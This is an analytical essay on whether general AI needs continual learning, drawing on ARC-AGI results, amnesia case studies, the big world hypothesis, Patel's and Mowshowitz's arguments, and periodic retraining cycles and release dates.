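People are the only known example of general intelligence, so researchers can't work out what it requires by comparing different examples. Biologists can do this for flight by comparing birds, bats and insects. Bats fly without feathers, so flight doesn't require them, but all three have wings. People have bodies and childhoods, need sleep, and keep learning throughout life. Some of these traits may be essential to general intelligence, and others may be accidents of how people evolved.

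Abilities that always occur together in people may not depend on each other. In 1979, Hofstadter guessed that a program would need general intelligence to play chess at world-championship level. It was a natural guess, because every player that strong was a person who could also hold a conversation about poetry. Chess programs later reached that level without being able to hold a conversation.

AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collects claims, published up to 2019, about what machines lack. The claimed gaps include models of cause and effect, abstract rules, common sense, and the ability to handle hierarchical structure, such as phrases nested inside other phrases. Many of the claims come from researchers who compared machines with human minds. AI Impacts says in a note that one could dispute whether any given capacity is required.

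Researchers long disputed, for example, whether machines needed linguistic structure. People seem to handle sentences as nested phrases, and many researchers expected machines would have to do the same. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalls one of its inventors stressing that its design owed little to any insight about language. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin told Quanta Magazine that he still considers it conceptually the wrong model for language, but that he hadn't realized what it could do with enough data.

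Language may still require hierarchical structure even if engineers don't have to build it into a transformer, because the transformer may learn it from its training text. The human example alone isn't enough to determine whether a feature of human minds is unnecessary, necessary but learned in training without being built in, or necessary and hard to get.

### What the lists leave out

A list of required capabilities can't include obstacles that nobody has noticed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked about 550 people which research approaches might contribute most to AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Respondents could pick several answers. Of the 170 who replied, 39.6% chose neural networks, 35.5% chose large datasets, and 32.5% chose methods "currently completely unknown", slightly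 more than the 29% who chose whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software. About a third of the respondents therefore thought that something important might still be undiscovered.

The Winograd schemas had this problem on a small scale. Kocijan and colleagues found that the collection covered some physical, spatial and social reasoning, but only one schema was about what people think other people believe, and almost none required knowledge of crafts or farming. A system could answer every schema correctly and still lack common sense in areas the schemas' writers hadn't thought to include.

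A list of requirements for AGI may omit something necessary, so meeting every requirement on it would not show that AGI had arrived. Omissions make AGI look closer than it is, while unnecessary requirements make it look further away. The two errors may partly cancel out, but forecasters have no good way to tell which is larger.

Yudkowsky goes further. He argues that to know AGI is decades away, people would have to know which advances are missing and how hard each one will be, and that they probably won't know this until they have made them all. He points out that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

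Yudkowsky tested his view at a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking dishes, and the other said scores on Winograd schemas, then between 50% and 60%, would not reach 80% or 90%. Yudkowsky argued that people who can't say what will be impossible in two years shouldn't be confident about what will be impossible in ten.

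The second panelist did better than the anecdote suggests. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay put the deadline about a year away, and in the timeline that Kocijan and colleagues give, no system got close to 90% on any version of the test until June 2019. The prediction seems to have been right, though probably by less than a year, and the same prediction over five years would have been wrong. Experts can apparently rule out some feats over short periods, but they would need to know much more than that to say what AGI requires.

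The argument also doesn't support the view that AGI is close, because if nobody knows how many pieces are missing, the number could be large. Yudkowsky accepts this and says he isn't claiming AGI is imminent.

### When does an ability count as solved?

Researchers name most of the missing abilities with ordinary words that have imprecise meanings, and even technical terms can be ambiguous. The Winograd schemas, for example, test whether a model can resolve coreference, which is when two expressions, such as a name and a later "she", refer to the same thing. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that researchers define coreference in competing ways and that different benchmarks rank the same models differently. Models that did well on the standard tests often failed when he changed the context slightly, in ways he would expect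 a person to handle. Researchers can therefore cite evidence both for and against calling coreference solved.

"Understanding" is much harder to define. In 2020 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was tired of arguing on Twitter about whether language models understand anything. She and Alexander Koller argued in a paper that a system trained only on the form of language could never learn its meaning. They compared such a system to a very clever octopus that picks up the patterns in people's messages without knowing anything about life on land. Bender recalls that Koller expected a peer-reviewed paper to end the argument. It continued, probably partly because the two sides disagreed about what would count as understanding.

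A stricter test doesn't necessarily help. Some researchers proposed that a system should also explain its answers to the Winograd schemas. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* notes that free-form explanations would probably introduce new ambiguity and make the answers harder to mark. In general, according to Kocijan and colleagues, the tests that are easiest to mark are often the least conclusive. Continual learning has the same difficulty, since researchers already disagree about whether saved notes count as continual learning.

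### ARC-AGI: puzzles built to resist scale

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1, published in 2019, to avoid several of these problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only simple ideas such as counting and symmetry. They differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing old answers should help little.

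For five years the test mostly did what Chollet wanted. Language models grew enormously between 2020 and 2024, and their scores rose by only five percentage points. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, then broke the pattern. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, brought out a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. These are some of the scores it has reported:

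| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | not yet released |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | not yet released |
| December 2024 | o3, preview version | 75.7% | not yet released |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | 53% | about 3% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 77.1% |

The preview version of o3 reached 87.5% when it used about 170 times as much computing power. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026.

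LeGris and colleagues at New York University reported in 2024 that ordinary people averaged about 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested more than 400 people, who averaged about 60%, and it kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. The best models now score above the average person on both tests, though people and models didn't always face the same puzzles.

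One reading is that the test worked and researchers found a new idea. Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, and said nobody could have got its results by giving GPT-4 more computing power. If so, the skeptics were right that larger models alone would not be enough. But it took only about five years to find the missing idea, and the company that found it was already building language models.

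The models may instead have passed without the ability. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize later noticed that Gemini 3 used the test's number code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. This suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so a model that scores well after heavy practice could have the skill without being intelligent in his sense.

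The change of version somewhat supports this second reading. The released o3 fell from 53% to about 3%, while the average for people hardly moved, as one would expect if o3's skill was closely tied to the first kind of puzzle. However, models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose most of the way to the maximum within a year, and puzzles whose answers developers haven't seen are hard to solve from memory alone. Both readings are probably partly true. ARC Prize has since moved on to interactive environments in ARC-AGI-3, and a high score there will raise the same question. This argument is at least more precise than the one about understanding, because the two sides can check their claims against hidden puzzles, published costs and human scores.

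### How much does persistence prove?

Some weaknesses have stayed on the lists for decades. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in neural networks in 1989. Cremer's experts named continual learning as a limitation thirty years later, and GPT-5 still scored zero for storing long-term memories in 2025. Machines improved at other tasks over the same period, going from losing to chess champions to writing passable essays.

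This is some evidence that continual learning is different from the items that have already been solved. Yudkowsky's point about cheap tricks helps explain why. If the tasks easiest to cheat at are solved first, then a task that remains unsolved after decades of work is less likely to have an easy workaround. A forecaster should therefore take continual learning more seriously than a weakness that somebody noticed last year.

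But old problems are sometimes solved quickly. One argument AI Impacts collected was that machines still couldn't do several things researchers had set out to achieve decades earlier, such as handling objects well with a robot arm and answering open-ended questions. Within a few years, chatbots were routinely answering open-ended questions. Computer chess had also been a research problem for almost half a century, yet a narrow method was enough for Deep Blue to win.

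The number of years a problem has gone unsolved is also only a rough measure of the effort spent on it. Until recently, few AI products were good enough for learning after release to matter commercially, so less effort may have gone into continual learning before about 2020 than the number of decades suggests.

A problem's persistence shows that it is hard, but AGI may not require solving every hard problem. A problem can stay unsolved for a long time because people have found a way around it. In more than a century of aviation, engineers have never made a practical airliner that flaps its wings, and airlines have done well without one.

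## Does human learning show that AGI needs continual learning?

Birds and airliners both need lift to fly, but airliners don't flap their wings. Continual learning could be a requirement for general intelligence, as lift is for flight, or only the way humans achieve it, as flapping is for birds. The main argument that it is a requirement starts from how people get better at their jobs.

### Patel's argument in steps

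Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that large companies haven't rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get humanlike labor out of the models, not because managers are slow to act. He thinks people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, study their own failures and make small improvements as they practice.

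1. Much of an experienced worker's value comes from what that person has learned on the job.
2. Nobody could have taught most of this beforehand, because it is specific to the workplace, hard to put into words, or new.
3. A present model keeps almost none of what it picks up during a session. Written notes carry some of it over but lose too much.
4. The model therefore does the job about as well in month six as on its first day.
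5. Most white-collar jobs need someone who improves, so present models can take over many tasks but can't replace most workers.
6. AGI must match people across nearly all cognitive work, so it needs continual learning.

The argument relies heavily on an assumption that Patel mostly leaves unstated, that nobody could have taught this knowledge in advance. If a developer could give a model everything a firm's best editor knows before deploying it, it wouldn't matter much that the model learned nothing afterwards. The final step goes a little beyond Patel's essay and depends on how one defines AGI.

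Patel supports the claim about notes with a thought experiment. A child normally learns the saxophone by blowing into it, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who has to play Charlie Parker from the notes alone. Patel says this would never work, however good the instructions became. He had seen something similar in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which condensed long sessions into summaries. It would often undo a hard-won optimization because the summary left out the reason for it.

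Further training changes the weights, so it could in principle do better than notes. But Patel's human editors didn't need anyone to build a special training environment for each part of their job.

The claim that models keep almost nothing is true of their weights, but it is harder to assess for complete products with memory features. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces the benchmark ImprintBench because existing tests don't show whether such a system has done more than memorize. A system that had absorbed a new fact, rather than just memorized it, could drop an outdated belief, combine the fact with older knowledge, and bring it up when it was only indirectly relevant. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents another benchmark, in which agents repeatedly query unfamiliar databases. A good learner should get better at this and cope when a database's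 layout changes.

### Does the argument need people at all?

Arguments of this kind mix two claims. The weak one is that AGI must learn continually because people are generally intelligent and learn continually. The strong one is that the work requires knowledge that can only be gained by doing it, so anything that does the work must acquire that knowledge, whatever kind of mind it has.

The two versions differ on a hypothetical worker who never learns anything new but starts with every fact and skill the job will ever require. Someone who holds the weak version must say that this worker isn't generally intelligent, while someone who holds the strong version would object only that such a worker can't exist, because the job will require knowledge of things that haven't happened yet.

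Patel uses both versions. He takes people as the standard when he forecasts AI that learns on the job as "easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly" as a human. He describes the job itself when he lists what a video editor should know after six months: Patel's preferences, his channel, and what works for its audience. Much of that knowledge doesn't exist until somebody publishes videos and sees how viewers respond.

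### How brains add knowledge without losing it

The human example does at least prove that continual learning is possible, and neuroscientists have some idea of how it works.

In the usual account, the brain divides learning between two systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly. According to Transformer, it puts them in largely separate groups of neurons, so a new memory doesn't automatically overwrite the old ones. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes its connections slowly, more like an artificial neural network.

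*What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains why a brain might need both a hippocampus and a neocortex. Once the hippocampus has stored an experience, the neocortex can learn it gradually, mixed in with many others. This mixing protects what the neocortex has already learned.

Part of the process seems to happen at rest. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe experiments in which rodents paused after moving through a space. During the pause, the neurons that mark particular places became active again in the same order or in reverse, much faster than during the movement. Recent experiences also replay during sleep, and researchers have linked this replay to forming lasting memories.

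Ordinary training of a neural network has no equivalent of the hippocampus. It adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the current examples, and if those all come from a new task, the calculation leaves out errors on the old one.

A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how learning a new task can undo an old one. Suppose the network outputs *a* + *b* for inputs from the old task and *a* alone for inputs from the new task. The old task requires an output of 4, and training has settled on *a* = 2 and *b* = 2. The new task requires an output of 5. Training on the new task alone moves *a* to 5 and leaves *b* at 2, so the output on the old task becomes 7 instead of 4.

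The network had enough capacity for both tasks, since *a* = 5 and *b* = −1 gets both right, and training on old and new examples together would have found those values. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that a lack of capacity can't be why real networks forget either, because they lose old abilities when they learn tasks one after another but keep them when they learn the tasks in parallel. Erden thinks replaying stored examples only works around the problem, because the store keeps growing as long as the agent learns.

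Erden also writes that present AI completely obliterates old knowledge when it learns something new, which is too strong a claim for large language models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that developers train these models in several very different stages, which couldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before. Larger and pretrained networks tend to forget less. Old knowledge also often survives inside a network that has started to perform badly, and retraining the output layers can make it usable again. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may instead forget more, so the question isn't settled. Still, forgetting now looks more like a matter of degree than it did when researchers mostly studied small networks.

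*What are the real problems of continual learning?* finds a larger gap in cumulative learning. A mathematician who already knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, but they don't necessarily learn a new field as efficiently as one might hope after so much practice. Cumulative learning is closer to what Patel admires in his editors, who do much more than avoid forgetting.

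### What amnesia shows

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy. The operation took about two-thirds of the hippocampus on each side. Molaison's seizures eased, but for his remaining 55 years he formed almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*. He couldn't recognize the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom.

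*Memory, modelling and Marr* suggests that cases like his may have influenced David Marr, who in 1971 published an early theory of the hippocampus as a "simple memory". The link between the hippocampus and memory was hard to confirm. Researchers' first attempts to reproduce the condition in monkeys and rats mostly failed, because the animals could still learn.

Molaison's intelligence stayed normal after the operation. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* describes how he could name objects, hold a conversation and answer questions about things he had learned long before it. This is a problem for the weak version. General intelligence and the ability to learn new facts usually go together in people, but the surgery removed most of Molaison's ability to learn new facts and left his intelligence intact. It would be odd to say that he was no longer generally intelligent, and if a person can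 reason well without forming new memories, perhaps a machine can too.

His case doesn't show that intelligence can develop without continual learning, since he had learned normally for 27 years before the operation. That matters less for AI, because pretraining can take the place of those years. After its release, a language model is roughly in Molaison's position after the operation, although its context window holds far more than 30 seconds of conversation.

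Molaison also kept more ability to learn than short accounts of him suggest. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* notes that he could still learn new motor skills and that he built a mental map of his house by walking through it every day, so he is not a clean example of intelligence without any continual learning. He also fits Patel's saxophone example poorly, because someone with his injuries might well have improved at an instrument through practice while forgetting every lesson. A language model with a notebook has almost the opposite problem, since it can look up what the teacher said but gains no skill from practicing.

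Testing the strong version requires knowing how well people with such injuries can work. A patient known as Jon was deprived of oxygen around birth, which left each hippocampus about half the normal size. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* gives his verbal IQ as 108, in the average range, and reports normal performance in language, perception and executive function. He attended a normal school until he was 18 and can learn facts, but his memory for events is very poor. That impairment "makes it difficult to work", and at 28 he was a gardener's assistant.

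The strong version predicts this pattern. Jon reasons normally and knows plenty, yet he struggles at work because he can't remember what happens there. This is only one case, and unlike a computer, Jon can't search a file of notes in a fraction of a second. He also lost only part of continual learning, since he kept acquiring facts through childhood. But even this partial loss seems to have hurt him more at work than his test scores would suggest. If AGI means matching people across nearly all cognitive work, a machine with Jon's or Molaison's memory wouldn't count, however well it reasoned.

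### Is the world too big to learn in advance?

The strong version fails if developers can supply the necessary knowledge before a system starts work. Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have a general argument that they can't, which they call the big world hypothesis. As Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarizes it, the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has only approximations and must keep updating them. Sutton finds the term "continual learning" strange because, he says, nobody before the current boom would have talked about learning that wasn't continual.

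Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that making a model bigger would not largely remove its need for updating. Earlier formal versions of the hypothesis put an explicit limit on the agent, which then did best by adapting all the time rather than settling on a fixed solution. But a limit chosen by the researcher can be arbitrary. Lewandowski and colleagues instead make the agent part of the environment it is learning about. This constrains the agent whatever its capacity, because even a larger agent is only one part of the world.

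The hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't show that AGI needs continual learning. AGI only has to match people, whose knowledge of the world is also incomplete. The hypothesis also leaves open how quickly an approximation goes out of date and how serious the errors are. Someone on a news desk needs new facts every hour, but a tax adviser might manage with one update a year, when the law changes, so occasional retraining might be enough for the tax adviser's job.

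Sutton and Javed also have a stake in the question because they founded Oak Lab, a company meant to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They aren't pessimistic about meeting the requirement, and Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

Dupoux and colleagues make a more practical case, pointing out that teams of engineers currently choose the data, design the training and rebuild the model when it no longer fits its surroundings. The real world differs from the training data in two ways that a bigger dataset can't fix. It is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare cases never run out, and it keeps changing.

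Changing conditions support the strong version better than rare cases do. A good enough reasoner might handle a rare case it had never met, as a competent mechanic handles a strange fault. But a system can't work out by reasoning alone which database column the company's engineers renamed overnight.

Dupoux and colleagues want AI to have three abilities that animals have: choosing what to learn from, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing. Their proposed design has one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that switches between them. They think broad, fully autonomous learning systems are probably decades away.

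That target is much more ambitious than an office assistant that has improved by its sixth month, so their estimate is a poor guide to when Patel's milestone will arrive. They also start from the idea that AI needs autonomous learning to work reliably in the real world, and most of the paper is about how to build it. Even they describe their design as inspired by natural intelligence but "not strictly bound to replicate it", which is hard to reconcile with the weak version.

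### Aircraft, saxophones and office workers

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert objects to the aim of making language models more like people. He compares the industry to aircraft builders who have stopped trying to build a bird and are trying to get from the Wright brothers' machine to the Boeing 737 as fast as they can. He also likens the dispute over continual learning to an older one about reasoning, because he thinks language models do reason and will also learn continually, though neither in the way people do.

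This answers the weak version well but not the strong one, because Lambert agrees that the systems will learn continually. He even says that human labor takes an immense amount of context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* uses the same analogy to make a more specific suggestion: aircraft got lift from powerful engines and large fixed surfaces instead of flapping, and AI might likewise get by with large context windows and good retrieval of stored information. AI would then still need to learn continually, but not in the way humans do.

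Lambert also means something different by AGI. He thinks existing models already qualify, and he denies that AGI has to be able to step into a human worker's job. On that definition, AGI can't require continual learning, since models without it already qualify.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the saxophone example, arguing that a developer can do things that no music teacher can. The developer can write instructions millions of tokens long, give the student new tools, and start again with exactly the same student, in the same mental state, as many times as needed. Mowshowitz is confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly.

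He is probably right that an AI doesn't have to learn the way humans do to get the result. But in his version, somebody still has to work out what went wrong after each attempt and change the instructions or the program accordingly. People would then be doing the learning, which is part of the job the AI was supposed to take over. This would count against the system if AGI has to manage by itself, though an employer might not mind.

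Mowshowitz suggests ordinary remedies for Patel's everyday complaints. A writer could start each session by giving the model curated examples of his style. A programmer could record the reason for an optimization in a comment next to the code, as human programmers already do.

Mowshowitz also thinks Patel's comparison leaves out how much time and money human learning takes. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and many employees aren't profitable for years. He quotes an estimate from the model Claude Opus, which he finds reasonable, that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, and that a little less than half of that learning happens on the job. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, but if it is roughly right, more than half of workers' learning time is spent off the job, on things a developer might be able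 to teach a model in advance.

Finally, Mowshowitz doubts that Patel's work is typical. Patel is an unusually accomplished performer whose editors have to learn a particular taste. Most hours of white-collar work, he says, are much less bespoke and don't depend on subtle memories of earlier work. This limits the strong version to some share of jobs, but neither has measured that share.

### What copies and prior knowledge change

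Copies of a model share the same weights, so a developer who trains a lesson into the model can give it to every copy, whereas a human employee's experience stays with that employee. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Ryan Greenblatt calls this "learn once deploy many" and lists it among the tricks that should let AI reach very high performance despite learning inefficiently.

Sharing helps most with knowledge that many workplaces have in common. Ten thousand copies working for ten thousand accountants could learn a lot about accounting. But knowledge of one client's habits is mainly useful to one firm, which may not want a developer to collect it.

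Models also start with much broader knowledge than any new employee. A new video editor may have to learn the software, the craft and the channel, while a model might need to learn only the channel. Comparing an AI with a human beginner therefore exaggerates how much the AI has left to learn. But broad knowledge doesn't include the facts about the channel, and the strong version is about those facts.

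Greenblatt also questions whether a lack of learning causes most failures. When he replied to Patel in mid-2025, AI agents working alone couldn't match human software engineers who had three hours for a task. He thought the AIs usually failed because they were bad at working as agents or were generally confused. Tasks this short don't require six months of experience with a client. He thought a lack of learning was plausibly the limit on Patel's podcasting tasks, but he expected simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning to solve the problem if someone made it an easy-to-use feature.

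Greenblatt's observation is about which problem held agents back first in 2025, and AGI can require an ability even if lacking it isn't the current obstacle. Agents have improved a good deal since then. As they make fewer mistakes within a task, their failure to carry lessons from one task to the next will probably explain more of the remaining gap between them and experienced workers.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* treats continual learning as important but cautions that it is "not obviously a necessary feature" for any particular goal. Language models have apparently reached new mathematical insights, for example, even though a mathematician may learn a new area more efficiently. Mathematics suits models because most of the necessary knowledge is public and changes slowly. But AGI has to cover nearly all cognitive work, including work that depends on knowledge that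 is neither public nor slow to change. Continual learning could therefore be unnecessary for many impressive goals and still be necessary for AGI.

### Which version survives?

The weak version of the argument fails. Molaison kept his intelligence after losing most of his ability to learn new facts, and even the researchers most inspired by animals don't claim that a machine must copy them.

Human learning supports a narrower claim than the strong version. A system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work has to learn facts that weren't in its training data, including new ones, keep them for months, and use them without being reminded each time. The human case doesn't show that the system's weights have to change, or that it has to learn immediately or as fast as a person.

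Patel's conclusion that present models can't replace most workers also requires the premise that what people learn at work is hard to write down. Some of it is easy to write down, such as a client's deadline or the new name of a database column, but a feeling for when an interview has become boring is more like knowing how to play the saxophone. A model with good notes might do most jobs if they depend mainly on knowledge that can easily be written down. If they depend heavily on the other kind, something inside the model will probably have to change.

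## Could periodic retraining replace continual learning?

A developer can update a model's weights even if the model learns nothing on the job. If the developer trains each new version of an AI office assistant on records of the work its copies have done, the assistant will improve every couple of months, and the people it works for might not care whether it improved through retraining or by learning on the job.

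### The retraining cycle

1. The developer releases a version of the model with fixed weights, and many copies of it start work.
2. The developer collects records of that work, along with any sign of how well it went, such as whether a programmer kept the model's code or an editor rewrote its draft.
3. Engineers filter the records. They take out private details and duplicates, decide which work was good, and turn the result into training material.
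4. They train the model on the new material, mixed with some of the old.
5. They test the result, both for what it has gained and for what it may have lost.
6. The new version replaces the old one, and collection starts again.

The fourth step mixes in old data to prevent catastrophic forgetting, just as training on both tasks together would have prevented it in the toy network with two weights. A small sample of the old data often seems to be enough.

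Adam Ibrahim and colleagues tested a way to retrain finished models on new data in 2024. Developers normally lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, towards the end of pretraining, so a finished model responds only weakly to more training. Ibrahim's team raised the rate again, then lowered it as they trained on the new data mixed with a little of the old. Their models did about as well as models trained from scratch on all the data, using a fraction of the computing power. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues, reports that the method worked for models with 405 million and 10 billion weights, with almost no loss of performance on the original data.

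Both models are small by today's standards. Most of the experiments also covered only one change of dataset, whereas a model retrained every two months would go through 30 changes in five years.

Later results are more mixed. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which models with one to seven billion weights lost some domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension after training on a series of new instructions, and the larger models lost more. In other experiments, training on one task after another also weakened models' safety behavior. But a third group found that part of the loss was recoverable, and that freezing the lowest layers largely prevented it. Most of these experiments trained models on tasks in sequence, which the mixing is meant to avoid, so they are better evidence that the fourth step matters than that it fails.

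Further training can also teach a model about events that its earlier training didn't cover. Inc. Russia reports on a test by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who invented elections, typhoons and football results for the years 2030 to 2035 so that no model could already have been trained on the answers. Their method, Synapse, uses a second language model to write news stories, questions, and right and wrong answers about each event, then trains the first model on all of these. Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of the questions correctly after this training, compared with 54% with a rival method. It was less reliable on exact numbers such as wind speeds, for which looking up the answer in a database worked better. The researchers haven't yet tried Synapse as a running system for real news.

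Periodic retraining also requires the developer to still have the old data, which isn't always the case outside language models. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies models that predict when machines at Bosch will need repair. Over five years, Bosch introduced 25 new product configurations while older ones stayed in production. The machines generate so much sensor data that keeping all of it and retraining repeatedly is often infeasible. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. The study doesn't show that continual learning beats full retraining where full retraining is possible. Storing the old data is also a much smaller problem for language model developers, because their data is text.

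### Why a first AGI might learn this way

Developers of language models already do something close to periodic retraining, and they have a strong economic reason to. A first AGI built by extending present methods could therefore be updated the same way, without any new discovery.

One training run serves every copy of a model, so the cost per copy falls as the number of copies grows. Suppose retraining happens every two months and each round costs $100 million (an invented figure). With 10,000 copies at work, each round costs $10,000 per copy, which might be as much as a human worker's wages over those two months. With a million copies, it costs $100 per copy. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel makes a similar case on the laboratories' behalf, although he has doubts about it. The argument is that models may be a million times less sample efficient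 than people in training, but the developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

Copies also gather experience quickly. If 10,000 copies each work for one day, together they gain about 27 years of experience. Over a 60-day cycle they gain more than 1,600 years. These totals overstate how much there is to learn, since 10,000 copies that all reset passwords would produce little more useful experience than one. But if the copies worked as accountants, one of them would meet a problem that a human accountant sees once in a career every day or two.

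The AI 2027 scenario, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a very fast retraining cycle. In January 2027 of the story, a fictional company trains a model called Agent-2 almost continuously and updates its weights every day, using data generated by the previous day's version. Because the scenario is fiction, it is evidence only that some prominent forecasters think a developer could work this way. Much of Agent-2's practice comes from games, coding challenges and research tasks that the company sets, so it might become very good at AI research without learning anything about a particular customer.

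### How out of date would the model be?

A periodically retrained model is always somewhat out of date. Let *R* be the number of days between releases, and let *L* be the number of days from the end of data collection to release. The model's newest data is *L* days old on release day and *L* + *R* days old when the next version arrives, so its average age over the cycle is *L* + *R*/2 days.

The same formula gives the average time a lesson takes to reach users. If a lesson is learned at a random moment, the developer closes data collection an average of *R*/2 days later, then spends *L* days on training and testing.

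With *R* = 60 and *L* = 45, the average is 75 days. A correction made today would take effect in 45 to 105 days.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the facts change. If facts of a certain kind have a half-life of *h* days, a fact that is *t* days old still holds with probability 2 to the power −*t*/*h*. If a client's preferred writing style has a half-life of a year, the model's information about it has an 87% chance of still being right after 75 days. If the state of a project has a half-life of 30 days, the chance is only 18%.

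| Case | *R* (days) | *L* (days) | Average age (days) | Still true, half-life of a year | Still true, half-life of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily updates | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | over 99% | 97% |
| Monthly retraining | 30 | 14 | 29 | 95% | 51% |
| Retraining every two months | 60 | 45 | 75 | 87% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra, going by its knowledge cutoff | 75 | 126 | about 164 | 73% | 2% |

The inputs in the first three rows are illustrative, and the facts in a real job have many different half-lives. The calculation also leaves out anything that began after data collection ended, such as work for a new client the model has no information about.

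The last row uses real dates. OpenAI's technical page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026. The company released the model 126 days later, on 3 September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. A knowledge cutoff gives only a rough estimate of *L*, because later stages of training may use newer data. Still, 45 days looks optimistic for a large general model today.

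Skills usually go out of date more slowly than facts. A model that learned in March how to lay out a contract will probably still do it correctly in June. Retraining is therefore better suited to skills, and a developer can leave fast-changing facts to search tools and saved notes.

### What release dates show

OpenAI already replaces its main model about as often as the illustrative cycle assumes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, lists the release dates of GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025), GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February 2026), GPT-5.4 (5 March) and GPT-5.5 (23 April). OpenAI's own list adds GPT-5.6 (9 July) and GPT-6 Astra (3 September). The gaps between these releases range from 28 to 77 days and average 53. Without GPT-5.3-Codex, which was a coding model, the average is about 67 days. Adding GPT-6.2 Astra to the full series gives an average of 57.

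A new release doesn't always require full retraining, though. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on the same open-source checkpoint (a saved set of weights) as Composer 2 and improved it with further training. Developers of general models often don't say which of their releases began with new pretraining.

Knowledge cutoffs suggest that new releases can add surprisingly little new knowledge of the world. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a cutoff of 18 May 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra, only 18 days later than GPT-6 Astra's, although the two models were released 75 days apart. When GPT-6.2 Astra was released, the cutoff of OpenAI's best model went from 200 days old to 183. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has a cutoff in June. Customers get better models about every two months, but the models' knowledge of the world is roughly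 four to seven months old.

Knowledge doesn't have to lag so far behind. Developers can give a model a search tool for recent news, so they have little reason to hurry new text into the weights. But the lag makes frequent releases weak evidence that anyone is already running the cycle described above. Cursor is the best public example of that cycle.

### Cursor's faster cycle

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press a key to accept. The model handles over 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*), and Cursor uses the results to train it.

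Jain explains the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the programmer accepts is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. A model that maximizes this reward will show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The real reward is more complicated but works on the same principle. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

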